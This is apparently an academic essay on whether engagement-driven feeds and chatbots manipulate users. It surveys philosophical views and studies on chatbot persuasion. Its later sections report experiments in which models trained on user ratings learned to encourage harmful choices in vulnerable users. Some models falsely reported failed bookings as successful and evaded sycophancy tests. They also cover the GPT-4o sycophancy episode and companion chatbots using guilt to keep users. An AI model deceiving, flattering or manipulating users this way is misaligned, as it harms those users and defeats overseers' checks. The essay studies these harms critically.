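A defender of the third view can distinguish platforms from novels by drawing on what Bhargava and Velasquez say about benefits. A novelist can't make a thriller less gripping without making it a worse thriller, whereas a platform could replace infinite scroll with pages that end and still let people see their friends' photographs. This reply is better than pointing out that a novel is the same for everyone, doesn't change when its reader is lonely, and ends, because a long television series has most of these features and can still take over someone's evenings. Some free games use the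 same variable rewards as social media, and a defender of the third view should accept that they are open to the same criticism. Feeds of funny videos are harder to judge, because the ranking that keeps people watching may also find the videos they like.

Friends can derail plans too. In Graff's variation on the story, Alice's friend Brandon invites her to the concert while she is feeling insecure. He doesn't know about her mood and couldn't have predicted the effect. But friends can find out that someone wants to study, and a good friend will then stop asking. Aylsworth and Castro (2022), in *On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist*, argue that people have duties to protect others' attention as well as their own, so a friend who knowingly keeps interrupting may also be at fault.

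The more serious worry is that a standard based on risk condemns too much. Any service with a hundred million users, or even a football league, will predictably undermine somebody's autonomy. Chomanski (2023) similarly asks whether a right to attention would force us to condemn large parts of digital commerce.

Graff can reply that a pro tanto wrong may be justified overall, and that influence is a problem only when it is likely to leave people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be. Features such as indiscriminate exploitation of moods are meant as warning signs, which may turn out to be false. This reply makes the account more reasonable but leaves its threshold vague. The assessment also depends on what people would otherwise be doing, since a feed may look bad compared with an evening spent studying French but no worse than an evening of television.

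The fairest comparison is probably with the same service without the feature, since the company could have offered that instead. A platform would then be at fault for endless scrolling if a page with an end served its users about as well and made it easier for them to stop when they meant to.

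## Fourth view: neither is wrong unless it deceives or does real damage

On the fourth view, influencing someone wrongs her only if it deceives her or does her real damage. People influence one another all day by means other than argument, and the view holds companies that run feeds and chatbots to the same standard as everyone else. It therefore disagrees with the first three views, all of which can fault a feed or an assistant even when everything it shows or says is true and the user is content.

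Hardly anyone defends the whole position, though several writers defend parts of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few, if any, defences of the claim that manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target. Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation, and that when it is wrong, it infringes some other right. The fourth view adds that the rights at stake mainly protect people from deceit and loss. Critics reply that Gibert must find an infringed right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation and have independent reasons for believing that the right exists.

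### Buss on seduction and autonomy

If manipulation damages people's ability to run their own lives, it wrongs them even when nothing bad follows. The philosopher Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate or deceive people has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy".

Her example comes from Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*. Johannes makes Cordelia fall in love with him by lying about his feelings and his plans for their future, and then abandons her. Cordelia could have resisted, but she decided to commit herself to him. Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, set out Buss's reasoning in three steps:

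1. A person acts autonomously if she makes the choice that she sees as justified in the circumstances.
2. Deception does not prevent her from making such a choice.
3. So deception does not undermine autonomy, and whatever is wrong with it must be something else.

Buss applies the same reasoning to manipulation, because a manipulator usually relies on the target to make her own choice. The argument doesn't excuse Johannes, but it implies that his offence was something other than taking away Cordelia's autonomy.

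Buss also denies that an autonomous person would refuse to be manipulated. She thinks manipulation is often harmless or even valuable, and that romantic love may require a good deal of it. Someone who hides his nerves on a first date and chooses a restaurant for its flattering light is managing the other person's feelings, and few people would want a courtship without any of this.

Martin and Strudler reject the first step. They argue that the deeper a person's factual error, the less her choice expresses her own preferences, unless the error is her fault or part of a reasonable gamble. Columbus was wrong about reaching India, but he knew he was taking a risk, so his choice was still autonomous. Cordelia thought she and Johannes were both gambling on love. She had also come to trust him and relied on him for what she believed about him, and he compromised her autonomy by abusing that trust.

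This reply is convincing, but the fourth view already condemns most deception. It needs Buss's argument only for influence that involves no falsehood, and another of Martin and Strudler's examples is a harder case of that kind. A neuroscientist who hates dogs secretly implants in her dog-loving spouse just enough new desires to make him give away his schnauzer wholeheartedly. He sees his choice as justified and needn't believe anything false about the dog. Martin and Strudler think that if he found out, he should still be deeply unsure whether the choice was his own. No feed can implant a desire overnight, but one that slowly changed someone's tastes over several years would raise a milder version of the same problem.

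### Charm, advertising and seduction

One argument for tolerating such influence is that it is common in everyday life. People dress up for interviews, flatter their friends out of bad moods and tell stories that hold their listeners' attention. In *Defining Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) recalls a scene from the television series *Mad Men* in which an advertising man presents Kodak's new slide projector. He shows pictures of his own once-happy family and calls the machine a carousel that takes people back to a place where they are loved. He wins over his clients, though they learn very little about the projector.

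In an earlier article, *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), Sunstein calls this sort of manipulation relatively benign. He says manipulation can even be fun, and that trying to remove it from daily life would be "fussy and stern". Michael Phillips argued in 1997 that critics vastly overestimate advertising's power over consumers.

Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad. He counts as manipulation many small tactics that make social life easier, such as calming someone's insecurities so that a conversation can continue. The dispute is therefore partly about what the word "manipulation" covers. If such tactics count, most manipulation is probably harmless, but we can infer little from that about a chatbot designed to make people feel guilty.

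Seduction is a better test, because people welcome some of it and condemn the rest. Tillman, in *Ethical Seduction*, argues that it is neither good nor bad in itself, since people sometimes want others to woo them. *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* begins with a scene from a book about pickup artists. A man asks an uninterested waitress questions that bring back feelings of attraction, then links those feelings to particular gestures and touches that he can use on her. He may not have said anything false, and she may come to no harm, yet many people will think he has wronged her.

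*Sexual liberalism and seduction* describes a rule that allows any sexual activity without force, fraud or exploitation of someone's desperate circumstances, and argues that it is too permissive. The fourth view is a similar rule for feeds and assistants, so it also has trouble explaining what was wrong in the waitress's case. Its supporters could say that such techniques are objectionable because they often lead to regret. But then they would be condemning the man for taking a risk, even if this waitress regretted nothing. Graff's objection to feeds has the same form.

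### The welfare test

Welfarists judge actions by how well people's lives go as a result. On the version that suits the fourth view, an influence is objectionable if it leaves someone worse off, judged by her own goals and values. A smoker who wanted to quit has no complaint if vivid pictures of diseased lungs frighten her into quitting. Neither does a commuter who spends twenty minutes laughing at videos on the bus and is glad she did.

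Sunstein traces the welfarist objection to manipulation to John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who thought that people generally know best what is good for them. Someone with good reasons could simply state them, so a person who manipulates instead is probably serving his own interests. Sunstein therefore treats the norm against manipulation as a rule of thumb for welfarists, which usually works well but can lead to serious errors when the manipulator is well informed and wants to help.

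A welfarist can also object to manipulation before seeing its results. Jonathan Baron (2016), in *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation*, says manipulation is bad because it is designed to prevent good reflection or the choice that such reflection would produce. He uses "good reflection" to mean open-minded thinking that serves the person's own goals.

Sunstein agrees with the fourth view that a manipulative act can be good and that much manipulation does little harm. He disagrees with it about people who end up better off. If a dealer manipulates a customer into buying a car and she ends up loving it, Sunstein still thinks the dealer manipulated her. In *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), he argues that manipulation is wrong because it insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency, and because it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who usually know less about their lives.

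Sunstein's reply to critics, *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, leaves open whether dignity is part of welfare or a separate value, but insists that nobody can understand what is wrong with manipulation without considering dignity. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025), he calls for recognizing a moral right against manipulation. The happy car owner can still ask why the dealer didn't let her decide for herself. On the fourth view, she may be annoyed, but the dealer has not wronged her unless he deceived her.

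### Paternalism and free speech

Critics of manipulation can be paternalistic themselves. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller called various sales and marketing practices manipulative. Sarah Skwire suggested they did so because they considered the customers' choices too irrational to explain any other way. Someone who thinks short videos are worthless may likewise assume that nobody could really want to watch them for an hour, but a night-shift worker who watches them on his break may think they are worthwhile.

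Skwire's point is a good reason to ask critics how an influence works, not only whether they like the result. It is less useful as a defence of the companies, because if an outsider can't tell whether an hour of videos suits the night-shift worker, the engineers who tuned the feed to keep him watching probably can't either.

The free-speech argument is mainly about law. In the 2025 interview *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (Conversations with Tyler), Sunstein says that a chatbot, like a toaster, has no right to free speech under the American constitution. But its users have a right to receive information, and its producers have rights much as film producers do. Courts presume that restrictions based on the content of speech are invalid, although false advertising has no such protection. A ban on chatbots that falsely advertise themselves as licensed therapists would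 therefore be easier to defend than a ban on messages that make users feel guilty.

Sunstein also worries that a general legal right against manipulation would be too vague or too broad, and he would start by prohibiting the worst practices. These are good reasons for narrow laws, but they don't settle whether other manipulation is morally wrong, because people have a legal right to say many things that wrong others.

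### Assistants that strengthen judgement

Assistants could also make people better at deciding for themselves, which is another reason to resist a general suspicion of them. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a dilemma in which people face more complicated choices than they can handle, so those who refuse AI's help may become ineffective. But those who let software frame every choice may find that their priorities are no longer their own, which Koralus calls "autocomplete for life".

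Koralus's solution is to build assistants that ask questions and encourage open-ended inquiry, as Socrates did. Such an assistant might ask the borrower whether she expects to repay early, and whether low monthly payments matter more to her than the total cost. She might then understand her own priorities better than if she had read six lenders' terms and conditions by herself. Koralus offers this as a design principle, and experiments would have to test whether people reason better with such a system. Questions can also steer people. An assistant that asked only about monthly payments could lead her to an expensive loan without recommending anything.

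Koralus is much less permissive about well-meant steering. He mainly criticizes nudges, which influence people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. For example, employers nudge their staff when they enrol everyone in a pension plan and let them opt out. Sunstein defends many nudges partly by arguing that every choice has to be presented in some way. Koralus replies that for many choices the wording makes little difference on average, and that a choice can have a setting nobody designed, just as an old town can have a street layout nobody planned.

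He fears that AI could extend nudging to so much of life that it became "a kind of soft totalitarianism", even if it was meant to help. This is a problem for the welfare test, because a person might be glad of every suggestion she followed and still have little part in directing her life. Looking at each suggestion separately would not reveal that loss.

### The companion and adviser cases

Suppose the user in the companion case knows the chatbot feels nothing. He finds its plea touching, stays ten minutes and goes to bed happy. On the fourth view, nobody has wronged him. If he stays because the chatbot has convinced him it will be lonely, the company has deceived him. If he stays until two every morning and hates himself for it, the company has done him real damage.

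The same plea can therefore be innocent with one user and wrong with another. A friend can often tell which kind of person he is dealing with, but a company that sends the plea to a million people cannot. Sunstein's exception for helpful manipulators requires both knowledge and good intentions. A company that keeps the plea because it increases return visits may know a lot about its users, but it hasn't chosen the plea for their benefit. Welfarists who judge the company's policy, and not just one user's pleasant evening, have good reason to object to it.

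In the adviser case, a hidden payment is wrong on the fourth view if it leads the borrower to believe that the advice is impartial, even when the loan is the cheapest available. If she reads and understands a label disclosing the payment, and the loan suits her, she has no complaint. The difficult cases involve small losses. Suppose an assistant truthfully labels its recommendations as sponsored but words them so that borrowers hurry, and each pays $20 more as a result. No borrower suffers much damage, but a million borrowers lose $20 million. If "real damage" is measured separately for each person, the company could keep the money.

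Some manipulation is harmless and welcome. In an example from Martin and Strudler, a soldier returning from Iraq asks a friend to bring her husband to the airport without telling him why. The friend invents a story about needing help, and the husband is delighted to find his wife there. The friend deceived him but hardly wronged him, so even the fourth view's objection to deception needs an exception.

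The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harder example, in which a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and a friend manipulates her when she is tempted to go back. He supports her own decision and makes her better off, yet it would have been better to help her in some other way. Massimo Renzo's explanation is that even a manipulator who helps someone reach her own goal imposes it on her, because he doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

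Sunstein thinks individual consent can justify manipulation but transparency cannot. Someone who installs a running app because it will nag him has agreed to be made to feel guilty. The husband at the airport hadn't agreed to anything, but his wife could be almost certain that he would have. The woman's friend has less reason for confidence, and a company that tries a plea on strangers has even less. Manipulation seems to wrong nobody if the manipulator could safely assume the target would welcome it. If it merely turns out well, it may still be a minor wrong.

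### Who decides what counts as damage

The fourth view would most naturally let each person judge for herself, but her answer may depend on when someone asks. She may be happy while scrolling, regret it the next morning and feel differently again once she learns how the feed chose her posts. Sunstein says that a justified sense of betrayal afterwards is often the mark of manipulation, which is a reason to prefer the answer she gives once she knows how the influence worked. The husband at the airport would laugh on learning how he was influenced, whereas a borrower who discovered a secret payment would probably be angry.

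Even an informed answer can be unreliable if the influence has changed what the person wants. After a year with a companion chatbot, someone may sincerely say that he doesn't miss his friends, much as the man with the implanted desires doesn't miss his dog. An expert who overrules him is making the paternalistic judgement that the fourth view was supposed to avoid. Tarsney's test avoids this by relying on what the person himself would endorse on informed reflection, but he would be reflecting with the values he has now rather than the ones he had a year ago.

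Whether an app does damage also depends on what using it is compared with. *Preventing Theft* (2025), the epilogue to Sunstein's book, points out that people lose time and money when they buy goods they wish did not exist. A teenager whose friends are all on one app may be better off using it than being left out, and still wish that none of them had it. Using the app does her no damage compared with staying away on her own, but it may do her a great deal compared with a world where it never existed.

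## Does it matter that no one intended the manipulation?

Companies that run feeds and chatbots can often say truthfully that nobody there set out to manipulate anyone. The strength of this defence varies across the four views. It is irrelevant on the first view, and Graff's version of the third, on which the wrong is a kind of negligence, doesn't require an intention either. Its force is less clear on the second view. An accountant who lets his firm's bonus scheme skew his advice without noticing has let his client down, though people usually think of betrayal as deliberate. The defence matters most on the fourth view, which condemns deception. On most accounts deception is intentional, so a company might argue that a chatbot's unplanned falsehoods don't deceive anyone.

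### Reading intent from behaviour

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes machine manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It uses these to compare possible definitions but does not settle on one.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase the reward it receives in training. Suppose a feed is rewarded for every minute of use, and lonely users scroll for longer. If its choice of posts can make a user lonelier, the system has an incentive to make her lonelier. The strength of such incentives depends partly on the period over which reward is measured. No single post can make someone addicted, so a system trained only on the next click gains less from building a habit than one trained on a month of use. In 2023, several platforms seemed to be considering longer-term metrics, partly to reduce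 clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that this could encourage slower forms of manipulation that are harder to detect.

An incentive doesn't establish intent, because a system may never discover the behaviour that would earn the reward. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this is not a claim about the system's mind and does not excuse its designers. Henry Ashton, a co-author, has proposed more specific conditions for intent. The system must have alternatives, foresee that its action will cause the result, be able to observe that result, and benefit from it.

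A companion chatbot that pleads with a user to stay could have said goodnight instead, and the user's next message shows whether the plea worked. If training rewarded long sessions, the chatbot also benefits when he stays. Foresight is the condition that is difficult to establish. One test is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. An investigator could tell the chatbot that this user always leaves at once when someone tries to make him feel guilty. If it switches to an unfinished story that keeps him there just as well, it seems to be planning to keep him. If it goes on pleading, the plea is more likely a habit learned in training.

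Berger takes a similar approach to deception in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*. A system strategically deceives someone if it has states that work like a belief that something is false, a desire that the person believe it, and a belief that its behaviour will bring this about. Berger thinks purely behavioural definitions, such as Tarsney's, include simpler and less dangerous cases.

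Covertness and harm are hard to measure too. People may be wrong about how a system influenced them, and asking them about it can prompt them to agree that it did. Judging harm requires a guess about how they would have changed without the system.

Carroll and colleagues see problems with both including intent in a definition of manipulation and leaving it out. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition without it may count as manipulation a single reply that a system produced while trying things at random in training.

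### Manipulation that nobody asked for

Researchers have shown that an ordinary training objective can produce manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and trained it further to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the model about temptations such as drug use, as they might tell a therapist. In another, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that failed without users seeing the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging people to give in to temptation and telling others that their failed bookings had succeeded.

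The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, it scored the same as before training.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it did improve the model's test scores. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

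When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, the model usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and often showed a willingness to deceive users for the users' own good. The researchers caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model actually reached its answer, so it may not be evidence of intent. The targeting of gullible users is also ambiguous, because the model could have planned to exploit them or merely learned to associate signs of dependence with encouragement.

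The experiment used simulated users and a model that is small by today's standards, but larger models of the time, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. It shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial training does so.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition for an audience. They had two small models write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people chose between competing versions, and training reinforced whichever version most of them preferred. Although the models were instructed to be truthful, misleading or harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description had not mentioned.

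The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in one model's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. The same training reduced disinformation in the other model's posts from 7.78% to 5.53%. The sales results are also less clear than the paper's headline claim. Under one training method, the first model's rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, though it became hardly any better at selling. Some of its false claims may therefore have been side effects of a more emphatic style rather than tricks it learned because they worked. The other model did become more persuasive, and real people to whom El and Zou showed pairs of pitches preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases.

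### How a small bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how training on human ratings can increase sycophancy without anyone wanting it to. In an idealised version of this training, the new probability of each response depends on its original probability and its reward:

New probability ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards higher rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief half the time and corrects it the other half. Raters slightly prefer agreement, so every agreeing answer gets 0.5 more reward than a correction. If β is 1, the model will agree about 62% of the time after training. If β is 4, it will agree about 88% of the time. A model that originally agreed only 1% of the time would agree about 7%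 of the time after the stronger training, so a model that almost always corrected the belief before training would still usually correct it.

Shapira and colleagues find that such reward gaps are common in practice, and they derive a penalty for agreement that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. A developer who knows this work can still say it never wanted a flattering assistant, but it can no longer say that the flattery was impossible to predict or that nobody had suggested a remedy.

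### Products built to keep people talking

Some companies have deliberately trained chatbots to be engaging, though this is not the same as intending to manipulate anyone. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers trained a second model to predict whether a user would find a message engaging. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each user, and the app sent the one with the highest score. Because the app selected replies by predicted engagement, it worked much more like a feed than the usual contrast between selecting posts and writing sentences suggests.

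In tests on the app, this method made conversations up to 70% longer and increased the share of users who came back by more than 30%. In the simplest version, the training data labelled a message as engaging if the user replied to it, so the last message in every conversation counted as a failure. A message wishing the user goodnight would usually be labelled as not engaging, while one that made the user feel guilty enough to reply would be labelled as engaging. Irvine and colleagues measured engagement, not manipulation, so their results do not show that any of the chatbots used guilt in this way.

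Meta has used a more elaborate process for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *CharacterFlywheel* that the goal was to increase engagement. The main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Another model predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and Meta used its predictions to help select training examples. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much their users interacted with them.

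Meta overtrained one version on its reward model, and users engaged with it less. The company then limited how far later versions should outscore their predecessors on that model. Nie and colleagues also list the main features of replies that Meta monitored alongside its safety classifiers and adversarial testing. The list includes emojis, a preachy tone and unnecessary refusals, but no measure of guilt, dependence or difficulty in ending a conversation. Meta would therefore have noticed if a new version became less engaging, but these measures would not have revealed whether a more engaging version kept users engaged by making them feel guilty.

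### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this kind of mistake happens in a widely used assistant. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but none identified sycophancy as the problem. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company's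 launch process included no test for it.

OpenAI decided to trust the user data and finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it could see the problem and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the old version. According to its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised that testers' doubts could block a release even when user trials looked good.

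Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone wanted ChatGPT to encourage rash decisions, but companies have an interest in describing a bad decision as an oversight. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### What the companies knew

Journalists have described more warning signs than OpenAI did. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March 2025, the month before the update, the company's leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Slashdot's summary of the same New York Times investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, says that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone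 raised concerns about the model, but the company overruled them when tests showed that users kept coming back.

This agrees with OpenAI's account that user trials outweighed staff doubts, but differs on an important detail. OpenAI says users seemed to like the model, which is some evidence that it was good for them. Their repeated return to it is weaker evidence, since people also return to things they would like to give up.

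The newspaper also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. This count of reported cases doesn't establish that the chatbot caused them. Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, limited teenagers' use and banned open-ended chats for them after a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) says the company "admitted" that its chatbots can cause harm, but that is the commentator's word, and a company may restrict its product without accepting a lawsuit's allegations. Still, the restrictions make it hard for Character.AI to say that it is unaware of the risk.

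Some of the best-known evidence about feeds, such as the newspaper report about Facebook and teenagers' emotions, is also contested. Platforms' own practices are more revealing. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms have had to deliberately lower the ranking of clickbait and angry posts. A company that does this presumably knows that its system would otherwise show people too many of them. This doesn't show that the company knows about the feed case, in which the posts are pleasant and the harm depends on who sees them.

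Ignorance has become a weaker excuse over time. A start-up that trained a chatbot in 2023 to prolong conversations had less warning of the risks than one that does so today. *Position* (2026) describes sycophancy as a predictable result of training on ratings that reward affirmation. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Their paper, *Engagement-Optimized Care*, calls the risks from features such as constant validation foreseeable, and argues that companies should answer for their designs and incentives as well as for individual replies.

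### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

"We didn't intend it" can describe very different conduct. Suppose four companies run companion chatbots that send the same plea to similar users, and each user stays an hour longer than he meant to.

1. One company told a writer to make users feel guilty about leaving. It acted with purpose.
2. Another never aimed to make anyone feel guilty, but its analysts found that the plea works through guilt, and it kept the plea because use went up. It acted with knowledge.
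3. Another released its chatbot without investigating after a tester warned that it might be using guilt to keep people online. It was reckless.
4. The last never considered the possibility, although a careful company would have tested for it. It was negligent.

A company could also test carefully, miss the problem and correct it promptly once users complained. It might then deserve no blame at all.

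The company that acted with purpose usually deserves the most blame, but the one that acted with knowledge is not much better, since it accepted users' guilt in return for more engagement. The negligent company deserves less resentment, though it still owes its users a correction and perhaps compensation.

Going by OpenAI's own account, its decision to release the update falls between negligence and recklessness. Staff knew about the general risk, and testers sensed that something was wrong, but nobody had connected the two. If, as reported, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised this concern, recklessness is the better description. The quick rollback counts in OpenAI's favour, but it doesn't change how the company made the original decision.

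These distinctions also affect whether we should call the plea manipulation. Baron allows that a manipulator may be reckless about the means, so the reckless company could count as a manipulator, but the negligent company probably couldn't.

Whether the companies wronged their users is a separate question. One argument for caring about intent is that deliberately stepping on someone's foot is an insult as well as an injury. If manipulation is wrong because it shows contempt for a person's judgement, a merely careless company has not wronged its users in that way. But people are entitled to reasonable care as well as respect, so a surgeon who carelessly operates on the wrong knee wrongs the patient even if he feels no contempt for her.

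The user can therefore complain about what the plea did to his decision and about the company's attitude towards him. A lack of intent answers only the complaint about attitude. Whether the complaint about his decision is justified depends on which view is right. Under the fourth view, it could be unjustified even against the company that acted on purpose, if the user enjoyed the hour and believed nothing false, while under the first view it could be justified even against the negligent company. Knowing how much each company was to blame would not settle which view is right.

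### Responsibility for what a company can monitor and change

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue that companies can be morally responsible for harm from chatbots even if nobody intended it. On their account, a company is responsible if a reasonably prudent company could have foreseen the harm and taken steps to reduce the risk.

They compare chatbots with novels and video games. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men. Goethe couldn't watch people read the book or change the copies they owned. Game developers can study how people play and release updates. Chatbot companies can do more, since they can monitor individual conversations and quickly change how the chatbot responds. When the company behind the companion app Replika noticed that its chatbots were sexually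 harassing users, it reduced the chatbots' capacity for erotic roleplay.

Voinea and colleagues add that companies make some harms more foreseeable by blurring the line between fiction and reality. A chatbot might tell a user, "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday." Its makers can predict that some users will come to depend on it, though not which ones. Voinea and colleagues accept that some harms are unforeseeable and that automated monitoring often gets sarcasm and context wrong. They ask for reasonable precautions, not perfect safety, but they think a company may have to withdraw its product if grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts to prevent them.

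Companies could learn a lot by testing a companion chatbot on simulated goodbyes before releasing it, for example, which eases the worry that they would have to read people's most intimate conversations. A standard of reasonable prudence addresses a second worry, that companies will avoid finding out if knowledge makes them responsible, because a prudent company would look. The standard also fills a gap in the usual accounts of manipulation, which don't cover what a company ought to check.

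The argument is about responsibility for harm, so it doesn't settle whether a plea wrongs a user who is glad he stayed. It applies to feeds as well as chatbots. Feed operators also record what their users do and can change their rankings at any time, so they too can be responsible for harm they didn't intend.

The two kinds of company differ in how easily they can find the problem. Anyone who reads the assistant's transcript can see a plea. In a feed, each post is harmless on its own, and the pattern appears only when someone connects the posts with how a particular user feels. The feed operator therefore has a somewhat better excuse for missing the problem, but not for failing to ask users about it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month and have its ranking system take their answers into account. The operator would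 then learn which users were scrolling for longer than they wanted to, even if it never learned that loneliness was the reason.

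## How far assistants and feeds change beliefs and choices, and at what scale

How carefully a company should look for unplanned manipulation depends partly on how much its product can influence people. In a typical experiment on assistants, researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot and compare their beliefs or choices with those of people who did something else. In experiments on feeds, researchers change what volunteers see in their feeds for several days or weeks. Chatbots have often produced striking changes, but the two kinds of experiments differ so much that it is hard to tell which product influences people more in ordinary life.

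### Sponsored recommendations

In the experiment closest to the adviser case, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. The participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

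Participants chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when they used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. With a chatbot that listed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, the rate was 26.8%, not significantly different. The rate rose to 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, and a visible "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce it.

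This qualifies the second view. The chatbot sold many more sponsored books than the search page only when someone gave it a commercial goal. If people followed a chatbot's suggestions simply because it talks like an adviser, the neutral chatbot should have done so too.

In the transcripts, the chatbots praised the sponsored books in almost every conversation, but the best predictor of a sponsored choice was how they described the other books, either flatly or with warnings. They rarely made outright false claims. These are only correlations, because the researchers did not control which tactics the chatbots used, but they fit Tarsney's point that someone can mislead people by choosing which facts to mention. Only 22% of the participants whom the chatbots tried to persuade reported noticing any bias. When the researchers also told the chatbots to hide their persuasion, 15% noticed, and 40.7%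 still chose a sponsored book.

It is less clear that the chatbot left anyone worse off. At the end, participants could keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion and hardly changed in the search group. On the fourth view, most participants have little to complain about. But roughly one in seven people who had kept a book after a persuasive conversation gave it up once they knew how the chatbot had influenced them, which looks like the sense of betrayal that Sunstein considers a mark of manipulation.

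Books are cheap and largely a matter of taste, and the researchers asked participants not to look them up elsewhere. A borrower can compare interest rates, so it might be harder for a chatbot to sell her an expensive loan. On the other hand, real advertisers would not choose their targets at random, as the researchers did.

### Political persuasion by chatbots

The largest experiments on chatbots are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to chatbots that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. They moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the chatbot's side than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate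 that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points.

When researchers followed up a month after people had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. If other models' effects fade at the same rate, a 9.4-point shift would shrink to about 3.4 to 3.9 points.

AI seems to be more persuasive in conversation than through a single written message. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found in three experiments with 4,829 people that messages written by AI could change attitudes without any conversation, even on polarised issues such as an assault weapons ban. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages, a difference of about three points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories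 of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' British sample is large enough to detect a three-point gap reliably, so conversation probably helps, though the conflicting result suggests that the benefit may depend on the setting.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual helped only slightly. Giving some chatbots information about a participant's existing views, age, gender or party added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average. A companion chatbot that has talked to someone every night for a year has far more information about him, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect from more detailed personalisation.

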